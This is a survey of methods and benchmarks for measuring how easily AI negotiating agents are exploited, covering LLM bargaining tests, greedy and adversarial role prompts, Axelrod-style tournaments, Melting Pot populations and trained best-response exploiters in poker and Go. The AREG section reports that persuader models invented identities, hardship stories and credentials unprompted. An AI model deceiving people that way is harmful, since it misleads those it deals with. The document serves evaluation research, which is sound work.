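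U(oracle) − U(normal) = [U(probabilities) − U(normal)] + [U(true traits) − U(probabilities)] + [U(oracle) − U(true traits)]

The first bracket is the loss from poor inference, since it disappears if the model's guesses are as good as the correct probabilities. The second is the loss from remaining uncertainty. The third, which the paper calls control, is the loss that remains when the model has no uncertainty about its partner.

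For GPT-4o-mini, control made up 98% of the gap. Even when told the other side's limit, it could still get a poor price. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities closed only 1% of its gap, but once it knew the true traits, it did better than the oracle, which has to work from probabilities. For Grok 4.20, inference accounted for 18% of the gap and uncertainty for the other 82%. For Claude Opus 4.6, inference accounted for 18%, uncertainty for 53% and control for 29%.

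An agent could avoid some of the loss labeled "uncertainty". The oracle doesn't know the partner's limit either, yet it earns more than Claude Opus 4.7 with the same probabilities. The model acts well on known facts but poorly when it has only probabilities, so a partner can profit by hiding its limit.

No frontier model's estimate of its partner became more accurate over ten rounds of offers and messages, and some became less accurate. Accurate estimates also did not guarantee good prices. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate estimates of all 13 models but ranked ninth for surplus.

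### Harder bargains and impossible ones

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the negotiations by difficulty, counting them as harder if the range of acceptable prices was narrow, the agent was under more time pressure than its partner, or the partner was aggressive. Every model captured a smaller share of the surplus in the hardest group than in the easiest, with drops of 27% to 58%. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 0.78 to 0.45.

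The ranking also changed against the hardest group. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fifth and GLM-5.1 fell seven places, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from fifth to first. A developer who expects hard partners could choose the wrong model by relying on the overall average.

The models were much better at recognising when no deal could benefit both sides. Twelve of the 13 never made a deal in such cases, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one in about one case out of 600. By contrast, Bergemann and colleagues reported that frontier models accept deals that leave them worse off. TERMS-Bench gives each agent its price limit as a hard constraint, which may explain the difference. GLM-5.1 still sometimes offered prices beyond its own limit, and avoided a bad deal only because the partner wanted even more.

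An agent can also be too firm and too soft at once, which a single toughness score would not show. In a version with resale values and running costs, GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of 192 negotiations and lost money on 33% of the deals it made. It missed 80% of the available profit, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for the best hand-written rule.

### Adding a rigid strategy to a tournament

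TERMS-Bench compares agents that never negotiate with each other. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) instead asked which agent a person would want to send to a negotiation, given the agents everyone else sends. Pairs of agents divided a set of items that they valued differently. The agents included nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and hand-written strategies.

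The researchers used the results to estimate a *meta-game*, in which a player's only move is to choose an agent. They then looked for equilibria of the meta-game and measured *regret*, the amount a player could gain by choosing a different agent.

A tournament can miss an agent's weakness until someone enters a strategy that profits from it. For example, agent P accepts any positive share of 100 units, while agent F rejects anything below 40. If these are the only two agents entered, every pairing ends 50–50, nobody can gain by switching, and P looks as sound as F. If someone then enters a lowball agent that always gets to propose and always offers 5, anyone facing P can gain 45 by switching to the lowball strategy, while anyone facing F would lose 50 by doing so. Everyone choosing P is then no longer an equilibrium, but everyone choosing F still is.

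Smithline and colleagues tested models against a rigid hard-bargaining strategy called Tough, which exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, were the least exploitable and best balanced total payoff with fairness. One fairness measure was whether either side would have preferred the other's items. Adding strategic advice to the prompts reduced blatant mistakes.

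The difference between companies does not seem to have lasted. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 captured the most surplus in TERMS-Bench, while GPT-5.4 came eleventh out of 13. The tasks differ as well as the models, so the two results don't show that either company's models became more or less pliable. But a weakness found in one generation of models, or in one kind of bargaining, may not appear in another.

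### Models with instructions to be greedy

A tester can also give a language model a hostile role and let it decide what to say and offer. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) did this with a classroom negotiation exercise. Six parties discuss a building project with five open issues, and the options on those issues allow 720 possible deals. Each party has a private score for every option and a minimum total that it will accept. A deal passes if it satisfies at least five parties, including the one proposing the project and the one funding it. About 55 of the 720 deals pass.

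The roles correspond to different ways of weighing one's own score against everyone else's. If S is a party's score for a deal and w is a weight, party i looks for the deal with the highest value of

wᵢSᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼSⱼ

where the sum runs over the other parties, whose scores party i has to guess. A compromising party gives its own score no more weight than anyone else's. A greedy party gives its own score far more weight but still wants an agreement. An adversarial party also gives one victim's score a negative weight, and it would get more from a breakdown than from the best possible deal.

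The greedy role is thus meant to increase the partner's gain, and the adversarial role to harm others. The models received written instructions, not these weights. The adversary's instructions included isolating one party by pushing for deals that party would oppose but others might support.

GPT-4 was the best model available to Abdelnabi and colleagues. Groups of GPT-4 agents reached a passing deal in 81% of games when they had the best prompt design and every party was compromising. Adding a greedy party changed how the compromising parties behaved, and they could end up rewarding its demands. An adversary could build a coalition against its victim. When the researchers mixed models in one group, GPT-4 earned more than GPT-3.5 in the same role, so a party could do worse just because it had the weaker model.

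*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments with newer models. GPT-4o Mini reached a passing deal in eight of ten games and Llama 3.3 70B in seven of ten. The study also tested a version without negotiation, in which the project's proposer read the public description, guessed from names such as "Environmental League" what the other parties wanted, and proposed a deal alone. In many scenarios it did about as well as a full group. A high success rate in this game is therefore weak evidence that a model can negotiate, and even weaker evidence that it can resist a greedy partner.

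García and colleagues also point out that the game can test only how easily the project's proposer gives in. Only the proposer can put forward the final deal, and the program counts a yes from any of the other five parties whose minimum the deal meets, even if the model playing that party would have held out for more. A greedy party can therefore gain only by persuading the proposer.

Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer failed to separate their private notes from their public messages in 39% to 67% of responses. Any opponent could then read their plans and take advantage without bargaining hard.

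To see who benefits from a deal, the reproduction added the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same and rises towards 1 as one party takes everything. For n parties with payoffs x and average payoff x̄,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The measure gives a 50–50 split a score of 0 and a 95–5 split a score of 0.45. In the compromising game, GPT-4o Mini's groups scored between 0.11 and 0.15, depending on the prompt. The measure detects lopsided deals that success rates miss, but the score is the same whichever party got less, so a tester also has to check a particular agent's payoff to know whether that agent lost.

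### Comparing play with an equilibrium

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* (2026) takes a more theoretical approach. It places language models in simple auctions, markets and public goods games (where players decide how much to pay towards something that benefits everyone), whose equilibria can be calculated exactly. It compares the models' results with these equilibria and pits the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, gave way to strategic pressure and were prone to anchoring, which means letting an opening number pull later offers towards it. They often produced inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

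Payoffs against adversarial opponents are better evidence of exploitation than departures from equilibrium, because they show whether an opponent could take advantage of the departure. Departing from equilibrium can leave everyone better off, as mutual cooperation does in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. The combination of over-conceding and inefficiency is still worrying, because an agent that gives up surplus to secure a deal should at least get the deal.

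### Persuasion and resistance as separate skills

An agent that is good at extracting money from others may not be good at protecting its own. *AREG* (Adversarial Resource Extraction Game; Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim, 2026) tests the two abilities separately. One model plays a friendly fundraiser or salesperson and has up to ten turns to get money out of another model, which holds $100 and tries to keep it. A third model judges the game, counting only explicit, unconditional promises to pay. Eight models played each other in both roles, in 280 games.

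Each model received two chess-style Elo ratings, one for persuasion, based on the share of the money it extracted, and one for defence, based on the share it kept. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.33. GPT-5.2 was the best defender, giving up no more than 10% on average to any opponent, but ranked fifth in persuasion. DeepSeek V3.2 was the best persuader, taking up to 65% from the weakest defender, Mixtral, but ranked fifth in defence.

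Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that persuasion and resistance are different capabilities. The rankings fit that conclusion, but eight models are too few to distinguish no correlation from a fairly strong one. Either way, evaluators should test an agent's resistance directly rather than infer it from how well the agent bargains for itself.

In the transcripts, persuaders who asked for money in at least three steps succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 22% for those who made a single large request. More than half of all payments came in the first three turns, and after the fifth turn the chance of another payment fell below 4%. Defenders who asked for proof, such as the fundraiser's credentials, tended to keep more of their money, while those who flatly refused tended to keep slightly less. These correlations don't establish that asking for proof protects an agent. A defender may, for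 example, refuse outright because the persuader is already doing well.

The persuaders sometimes lied without being told to. Models that would refuse to play a scammer still invented identities, hardship stories and credentials when playing a friendly fundraiser. Role-play, unlike a script, can therefore produce tactics that the tester never wrote down.

But AREG is a zero-sum game, so an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect defensive score, even though it would never make a deal in an ordinary negotiation. A high resistance score should therefore be read alongside results from a test such as TERMS-Bench, where refusing counts against the agent.

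### What a fixed partner cannot find

The partners in TERMS-Bench respond to an agent's moves, but they follow the same rules with every agent and don't search for a particular agent's weakness. Suppose a third agent, G, holds out for 40 of the 100 units like F, but accepts 10 if the partner claims to have another buyer waiting. G would appear firm against a partner that silently offers 5 every time, or one that opens at 5 and slowly rises to 40. Only a partner that happens to make the claim would expose this weakness.

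The adversarial partner in TERMS-Bench probably fails to exploit a weakness in the models tested. Zhang and colleagues suspect that friendly messages make models concede too much, yet this partner is mostly hostile in tone. A partner out for profit would switch to a friendly tone with any agent that conceded more in response. Finding what works on a particular agent requires opponents optimised against that agent.

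A fixed script can also make an agent look tougher than it is. TERMS-Bench partners never walk away from an offer within their limits, and they become more willing to accept as the deadline nears. An agent that learned this could score well by holding out until late in the negotiation, without being any better prepared for a partner who does walk away.

Real partners improve over time, unlike scripts, so an agent that holds its own against today's script may still lose out to next year's models. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) reports on more than 5,000 games between more than 30 language models, covering the division of items, treaty bargaining and shared budgets. More capable models increased the joint payoff but also extracted more from weaker partners. The shift from fair to exploitative play fell within the range of current frontier models.

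## Testing against populations of unfamiliar partners

A scripted test pairs every agent with a few strategies from the same author. A population test uses partners written by many people or produced by many training runs, and averages each agent's results over all of them. Changing the population can therefore change an agent's rank.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each, every program played every other, and Axelrod ranked them by average score. Tit-for-tat won both the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 62.

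Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its partner in any single match, because it never defects more often than its partner does. It had the highest average score because it cooperated with most of the other programs and retaliated against the rest. Programs that defected first often ended up in long runs of mutual defection.

The result also depended on which programs were entered. "Tit for two tats", which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if someone had entered it. In the second tournament it came 24th, because some of the new programs exploited its tolerance of single defections.

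The three simple strategies for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma show the same dependence. In a population with equal numbers of each, always-defect averages 17.3 points, tit-for-tat 16.3 and always-cooperate 13.3. If two more entrants submit tit-for-tat, the averages become 15.2, 17.8 and 16.0, and always-defect drops from first place to last. In general, if *c*, *t* and *d* are the shares of always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and always-defect, tit-for-tat outscores always-defect only when

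8t > 10c + d

The 10 is the difference between the 30 points that always-defect takes from an always-cooperate partner and the 20 that tit-for-tat takes. A population full of partners that always cooperate therefore favours agents that exploit them.

### Two scores in rock, paper, scissors

An average also hides the worst match, so the rock, paper, scissors benchmark of Lanctot and colleagues includes a second number for it. The benchmark's 43 programs come from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Competitors wrote 25 of them, and the other 18 are simpler programs that filled out the first competition, such as one that always plays rock and one that follows the digits of pi. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds.

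The first number is the agent's average return per match against a program drawn at random from the 43. The second, *within-population exploitability*, is the highest average amount that any one of the 43 programs wins from the agent.

| Player | Average return | Most that any program wins from it |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (won the second competition) | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| Iocaine Powder (won the first) | 255.00 | 5.00 |
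| Phasenbott | 232.25 | 111.71 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201.00 | 45.80 |
| Biopic | 196.36 | 36.66 |
| Random play | 0.00 | 9.31 |
| Short-memory learner | −531.28 | 994.54 |

The short-memory learner used Q-learning, could see only the previous round, and had trained only against another learner of the same kind. One program in the population beat it in nearly every round. A version that could see the last ten rounds scored −0.52 and 8.62, about the same as random play.

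Random play is almost impossible to exploit, but it also wins nothing from weak opponents. Phasenbott, by contrast, earns 36 points more than Biopic on average but loses 75 more to its worst opponent. Lanctot and colleagues subtract each program's worst-case loss from its average return to get an overall score, which puts Biopic third among the 43 programs and Phasenbott seventh. This score weights the two measures equally, and the researchers note that another application might call for different weights.

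Greenberg and Iocaine Powder both keep a set of guesses about what the opponent will do next, work out a reply to each, and play whichever reply has done best so far. None of the learning methods in the 2023 paper beat both programs' overall scores, though the programs were about 20 years old. Chinchilla 70B, which had no training in the game, predicted the opponent's next move from the earlier moves, and the experimenters played the move that would beat that prediction.

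On average, the population's best exploiter of a program won 75.2% as much as the best of eight exploiters trained against that program. For most programs, the figure was between 50% and 100%. At 50%, a program would look half as exploitable as it is. Using the existing population takes much less computation, though, because the trained exploiters needed millions of matches.

Another experiment shows why agents should be tested against partners they have not trained against. A learner trained against all 43 programs won about 220 points a match from them. A learner trained without ten of the programs won only 120 to 130 points a match from those ten. A benchmark that let agents practise against its test partners would greatly overstate how well they handle new ones.

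### What changes when both sides can gain

Rock, paper, scissors is zero-sum, so a partner's steady winnings always mean exploitation. The average return carries over directly to games with shared gains, but the partner's winnings don't carry over directly as a measure of exploitation, because both players can gain at once.

Suppose the same formula were applied to the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, again with equal numbers of the three strategies. The most any partner earns is 30 against always-cooperate, 20 against tit-for-tat and 10 against always-defect. Subtracting these from the averages gives −16.7, −3.7 and +7.3, so always-defect scores highest by a wide margin. But the formula penalises tit-for-tat for being a good partner, because the partner that earns 20 against it does so by cooperating, and tit-for-tat earns 20 as well.

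The partner's gain over self-play is a better second number. Within this population, it is at most 10 for always-cooperate and zero for the other two. The tester can also report the least the agent earns with any partner. Keeping both numbers separate from the average prevents mutual benefit from being counted as exploitation.

Lanctot and colleagues suggest that testing against a population may be the only satisfying way to evaluate agents in games with many players or shared gains, because these games have no agreed definition of optimal play. They also warn that the method needs partners able to exploit agents' mistakes, which hobbyists had already supplied for rock, paper, scissors.

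### How Melting Pot builds a test

In most other games, someone has to create the partners. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, used reinforcement learning to produce them in bulk. The first release of Melting Pot had 21 games and more than 80 tests.

Each game is a small two-dimensional world, called a *substrate*, made up of a map, objects and rules. The agents under test form the *focal population*. They may train in the substrate for as long as their developers like, but only with each other. The benchmark then adds a *background population* of bots that the agents have never met. A *scenario* combines a substrate with a particular set of bots, and the agents do not learn during it.

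To make a bot, a designer decides how it should behave and trains it on a reward that encourages this, such as a bonus for collecting a certain object. For more complicated behaviour, the designer trains several simple skills and joins them with a short script. One such bot cleans a polluted river only while other players are cleaning it. The designer then watches each bot for 10 to 30 games and discards any that do not behave as intended.

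Scenarios differ in how many places each side fills. In *resident mode*, focal agents outnumber the bots, which tests whether a cooperative group can cope with a few outsiders. In *visitor mode*, the bots outnumber the focal agents, which must work out the bots' habits and adapt to them. Some scenarios split the places equally. In another test, copies of a single agent fill every place to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

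The score is the average return of the focal players alone. If *m* of the players are focal and player *i* earns Rᵢ, the raw score is

R̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ Rᵢ, summed over the focal players

To compare scenarios, the researchers rescale this to run from 0 to 1:

score = (R̄ − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where "lowest" and "highest" are the worst and best results that any agent achieved in that scenario. The lowest usually belongs to an agent that moves at random. The highest usually belongs to a specialist that trained on the scenario itself. Leibo and colleagues call this specialist an "exploiter", but it takes the place of the agent under test and does not play against it.

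### Partners who look for cooperators

One of the substrates is an eight-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. Players collect green objects, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player zaps another, the two receive prisoner's dilemma payoffs according to what each has collected. Two full cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. Players can see what others are picking up, so they can choose whom to approach.

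Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version trained on the agent's own reward and a prosocial version trained on the group's average reward. The table gives the range across the three algorithms.

| Who else is playing | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only agents that trained together | 7.1–7.3 | 18.6–22.8 | – |
| Two bots that always defect join six agents | 7.0–7.4 | 6.2–6.6 | 7.8 |
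| Four bots that seek out cooperators join four agents | 7.4–8.2 | 3.2–3.4 | 10.1 |
| One agent visits seven bots that always cooperate | 21.3–30.9 | 5.5–6.0 | 55.7 |

Among themselves, the prosocial agents earn nearly three times as much as the selfish ones, but they earn less than the selfish agents when playing with the bots in the third row. These bots trained alongside steady cooperators and defectors and learned to approach players they had seen collecting green objects. With them, the prosocial agents' returns fall by 82% to 86%, while the selfish agents do slightly better than they did among themselves. After rescaling, the prosocial agents score about 0.3 and the selfish ones between 0.7 and 0.8.

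Leibo and colleagues attribute such falls to agents learning only to cooperate in training, which left them exploitable by defectors. They suggest that the agents' best reply to the cooperator-seeking bots is to look like defectors, so that the bots leave them alone, and then cooperate with each other. An agent that had met only other cooperators would have had no reason to learn this. The bots also seem not to need to choose their victims, since in the second row two simple defectors among eight players were enough to bring the prosocial agents below the selfish ones.

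The last row favours the selfish agents, but for a different reason. The scenario rewards taking advantage of bots that always cooperate, and the selfish agents scored well by doing so. Powers and Shoham's criteria for learners also rewarded this behaviour. A developer who averaged the scenarios into one figure would credit an agent both for resisting exploitation and for exploiting others.

The benchmark can also report what the bots earn. In the scenarios where Leibo and colleagues measured this, bots generally earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues interpreted this as a benefit the agents brought to others, which is probably right for many of the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, higher bot earnings could be a sign that the bots are exploiting the agents.

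### When the scenario misleads

A scenario can reward a different strategy from the one its designers expected. In another version of the game, one agent visits seven bots. Each bot cooperates until partners have defected on it twice, then tries to defect on everyone for the rest of the game. The designers expected agents to do best by cooperating until near the end, but the selfish agents earned between 33.3 and 52.3, and the prosocial ones between 7.5 and 10.1.

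The rules of the substrate may explain part of this. After an encounter, the player who earned less loses everything it has collected and leaves the game for 200 of the 1,000 steps, while the winner stays and keeps its objects. Defecting therefore has advantages beyond the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) changed this rule so that both players leave for a while after each encounter, raised the lone defector's payoff from 4 to 5, and revised the scenarios. Prosocial agents then did better than selfish ones in the prisoner's dilemma. Because several things changed at once, the results cannot show which change mattered. But the finding that prosocial agents get exploited was about particular agents, rules and bots, and it did not hold when all three changed.

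The ranking of the algorithms changed too. In the original release, V-MPO came first of the three and A3C last. In the second, A3C came first under a new name, ACB. Agapiou and colleagues think this was mainly because they had added a component to it that V-MPO already had, though the new scenarios may also have contributed.

The 0-to-1 scale is misleading in several cases. In some scenarios the specialist did no better than random play, which makes the tested agents look artificially good. In a version of Coins, random play scored so badly that every trained agent seemed successful by comparison, even though none had learned to cooperate.

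Clean Up, another game in the suite, complicates the case for firmness. Seven players collect apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. In one scenario from the first release, three of the seven are bots that never clean. The selfish agents and the specialist earned nothing, while the prosocial agents earned between 3.5 and 28.4, depending on the algorithm, because they cleaned anyway. These bots never respond to pressure, so an agent that refused to clean until the bots did would have earned no apples.

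Other bots respond to the agent's behavior. In a two-player scenario from the second release, the partner defects until the agent punishes it by defecting, and then switches to tit-for-tat. An agent that always cooperates would be exploited for the whole game, while one that retaliates and then forgives could earn the full reward for cooperation. In another scenario, the partner cooperates for a while and then starts to defect. A population that mixes all these types can test whether an agent tells them apart, as long as the tester looks at each scenario separately.

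### The Concordia contest

Several of the Melting Pot researchers later applied the same idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a contest held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. The contest used Concordia, a simulator where agents describe their actions in ordinary language. Contestants submitted agents, and the organisers tested them with unfamiliar partners in situations ranging from haggling over a price to organising collective action.

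The agents had to find and secure mutual gains with whomever they met. They fell well short of reliable cooperation, particularly when it required persuading others or enforcing a norm. Enforcement is most relevant to exploitation, because an agent that cannot penalize a partner for taking too much has to rely on that partner's goodwill.

### Six models and changing partners

CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, uses language models as both the agents and the population. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played in every possible combination, including with copies of themselves. Each combination ran only three times, so the evidence comes from totals rather than single pairings.

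The benchmark uses the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. In a three-player public goods game, the players' contributions grow by half and everyone gets an equal share. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each do best by slightly undercutting the other, and end up at the lowest price if both keep doing so.

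When the models played these games only once, they generally defected, except for GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o averaged 0.72 points, less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself by defecting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.28, which required some cooperation from its partners because two defectors get only 1 point each.

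Repeating the game with the same partner helped a great deal. The models could see the last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. In two other versions, the models had a new partner every round. They could see that partner's recent record and, in the last version, the records of the partner's earlier partners. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% means that everyone cooperates.

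| Game | Same partner throughout | New partner each round, own record shown | New partner each round, wider records shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 36% | 4% | 2% |
| Trust game | 89% | 67% | 43% |
| Public goods game | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Average | 59% | 32% | 23% |

Cooperation can be stable in all three versions because players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who has a bad record, but the models punished bad records without rewarding good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. The models' stated reasons for their choices sometimes included reciprocity when the partner stayed the same, but not when partners changed.

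Showing the models more of the history made results worse on average, perhaps because they handle long records badly. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that free-riding is easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few uncooperative players can spoil interactions for everyone.

The ranking also nearly reversed. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the most with a constant partner but the least with a new partner each round, while Qwen3-30B rose from fifth of six to first. The differences are modest compared with the variation between games, so the exact order may not be reliable. Still, a developer who tested only one of these conditions could easily pick a model that does badly in the other.

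Some of the change looks like exploitation. In the first round of the public goods game with changing partners, models other than Gemini kept their money at least half the time. With the wider records shown, Gemini with reasoning averaged 0.95 points a round in that game. It could have guaranteed itself 1 point a round by never contributing, so it scored below its security level. The group's average was slightly above 1, so the loss isn't visible in that figure.

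### Reweighting the population

A simple average over the six entries assumes that an agent is equally likely to meet each of them. In reality, people tend to drop agents that do badly. Tewolde and colleagues model this with *replicator dynamics*, in which agents that earn more become more common. The population starts with equal shares. At every step, the share xᵢ of agent *i* changes to

xᵢ · exp(0.1 · uᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ · exp(0.1 · uⱼ)

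where uᵢ is what the agent earns on average against the current population, and the sum keeps the shares adding up to 1. After 1,000 steps, the researchers score every agent against the final population.

When the game is played once, this removes the agents that others were exploiting. GPT-4o disappears from the prisoner's dilemma population, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score falls from 1.28 to exactly 1 because the extra 0.28 depended on playing against GPT-4o. Across the four games, cooperation falls from 7% of the possible gain to 2%.

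When the same partners play repeatedly, the average instead rises from 59% to 99%, because agents that cooperate with each other earn more and spread. The same calculation is not possible for changing partners, because those matches do not give a separate payoff for each pair of models.

Axelrod saw a similar pattern when he took the programs from his second tournament and let each one's share of the population grow with its score. Harrington, a program designed to exploit its partners, had finished eighth in the tournament. It spread at first, then died out as the weak programs it exploited disappeared.

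The three-strategy population shows how this happens when the same formula is applied to its ten-round payoffs, starting from equal shares. Always-defect has the highest average at first, so it grows from 33% to about 44% of the population in three steps, while always-cooperate shrinks from 33% to 15%. With fewer cooperators to exploit, always-defect's average falls below tit-for-tat's, and it eventually vanishes. The population settles at about 96% tit-for-tat and 4% always-cooperate. Reweighting corrects the original ranking, in which always-defect came first only because a third of its partners never retaliated.

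### What reweighting cannot repair

The outcome still depends on the starting population. If tit-for-tat starts at 5% and the other two strategies split the rest equally, always-defect takes over the whole population. By the time always-defect has no one left to exploit, too few tit-for-tat players remain to earn much from each other. Equal starting shares are convenient, but they weren't chosen to match real populations.

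Duplicates also distort the starting shares. Gemini 3 Flash has two of the six places in CoopEval, so a plain average counts similar behaviour twice. Tewolde and colleagues therefore also use *deviation ratings*, which treat the choice between agents as a game and rank each agent by how little a user would regret switching to it from an equilibrium of that game. Adding another copy of an agent does not change this ranking, so the two extra tit-for-tat entries would not have changed the order of the three strategies.

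Reweighting can also hide pliability. Once the defectors have gone from the three-strategy population, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both earn 20 from everyone they meet, so their final scores are identical. Yet a new defector would earn 30 against always-cooperate and only 12 against tit-for-tat. The same could happen with language models. A score of 99% in a population that has lost its worst members is weak evidence of how a model would do if they came back or a new one arrived. The result from the original, mixed population is more informative about that.

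An agent can also do badly here even when the average payoff is high. In one of CoopEval's other versions, players could agree on binding side payments before the public goods game. The average payoff was 1.44, close to the 1.5 from full cooperation, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.85, while Qwen3-30B got 1.78. Claude's results varied widely between runs, but its average was again below the 1 point that each player gets if nobody contributes. After reweighting, its average rose to 1.15 because the agents that had profited from its generosity had become less common. A user whose agent still meets those agents would not get that improvement.

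Reweighting the population cannot add a partner that nobody entered, because that partner's share stays at zero. None of the three strategies defects only in the last round, so reweighting them would not reveal that tit-for-tat loses to a partner that does.

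## Opponents trained to find the best response

A learning program can find a profitable strategy that nobody thought to enter in a tournament. The tester freezes the agent so that it stops learning, then lets a new learner play against it many times and adjust its policy to earn more. When training ends, the tester freezes the learner too, runs new episodes and reports what each side earned.

Freezing the agent turns a two-player game into a single-player problem. The learner can treat a fixed agent as part of the environment because it answers each move with fixed probabilities. Timbers and colleagues point out that the best policy in such an environment is a best response to the agent, so the learner can search for it with standard reinforcement learning. If the agent kept learning, the best response could change during training.

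Against tit-for-tat in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the learner only needs to know which round it is and whether it cooperated in the previous one, because nothing else affects what tit-for-tat does. That leaves 19 possible situations, few enough to solve by hand. In any round but the last, cooperating lowers the learner's score by 1 but makes tit-for-tat cooperate in the next round, which raises it by 2. The best response is therefore to defect only in the last round.

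In very large games, testers have to approximate the best response, because an exact calculation may have to visit every decision point. Researchers have computed exact best responses for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. With free bet sizes the number is about 10¹⁶⁰, and for Go it is about 10¹⁷⁰.

### A shortcut for poker

Lisý and Bowling's *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) introduced *local best response*, an approximate best response that needs no training. It plays ordinary poker against a frozen bot but can look up how often the bot would take each action with each hand.

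It uses this to work out what the bot is probably holding. At the start, it treats all 1,326 possible two-card hands as equally likely, except those that contain any of its own cards. After each action by the bot, it multiplies the probability of each hand by how often the bot would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the bot always raises with two aces but only 10% of the time with two threes, a raise makes the aces ten times as likely relative to the threes.

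It then values each possible bet by assuming that there will be no more betting afterwards:

U(a) = f·P + (1 − f)·[w·(P + a) − (1 − w)·(c + a)]

Here *P* is the pot, *c* is what the exploiter must add to match the bot's last bet, and *a* is how much the exploiter bets beyond that. *f* is the probability that the bot folds, and *w* is the exploiter's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 100, there is nothing to match, and the exploiter considers betting 100. If the bot would fold 40% of the time and the exploiter would win 30% of the remaining hands, the bet is worth 40 + 0.6 × (60 − 70) = 34 chips. The exploiter picks the most valuable option, or folds if none is worth more than zero.

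Lisý and Bowling ran local best response against bots from an annual poker competition, including two of the top three from 2016. In matches against each other, the top three had been separated by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a forced opening bet). Local best response won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from every competition bot tested, while a player that folded every hand would lose only 0.75. All of the tested bots had weaknesses that the competition had never exposed.

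The exploiter's winnings depended heavily on when it could use its 56 bet sizes. It won 763 from a bot called Slumbot when it could use them throughout, and 3,763 when it had to wait until the third of the four betting rounds. It won more by waiting because it no longer bet heavily before learning much about the bot's cards.

Another bot represented its cards exactly but used only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 to it, although a full best response limited to those sizes would win 90. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response won 2,403 from the same bot, so a test using only the first setting would have found no weakness.

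### Replacing the poker rules with learning

Timbers and colleagues wanted a method that would work in other games, where nobody knows a good rule for valuing a position. Theirs, called ISMCTS-BR, combines a deeper search with a neural network that learns those values. It chooses a move as follows:

1. It draws the hidden information, such as the agent's cards, with the probabilities implied by the agent's moves so far.
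2. It plays the game forward in simulation. On its own turns, it favours moves that look good or that it has rarely tried. On the agent's turns, it uses the frozen agent's policy.
3. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the exploiter's payoff from there.
4. It uses the estimate to update the value of every move on the way to that position, then starts another simulation. After a set number, it chooses a move according to how often the simulations used each one.

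Training then adjusts the network to predict how the games ended and which moves the search preferred. Better predictions improve the next round of searches.

The researchers first checked the method on agents whose exploitability they could calculate. In seven small games, it earned between 94.9% and 99.9% of what an exact best response would earn against strategies that an equilibrium-finding program had only partly worked out. In the version of the paper published in 2022, the method was also tested in poker with fixed bet sizes, where it found 90% of the exploitability of a player that acts at random and 97% for one that always calls.

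Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, the method won 1.259 big blinds per hand. This was more than local best response won without the enforced wait, but less than a third of the 4.020 it won with its best settings. The more general method therefore missed most of a weakness that a simple, hand-tuned one had found.

Timbers and colleagues also tested two Go agents that differed in one detail of their training. Both were trained like AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. The first agent won 23% of its games against the second, but the exploiter won about 20% of games against the first and 40% against the second. The researchers concluded that the first agent was less exploitable, despite doing worse head to head.

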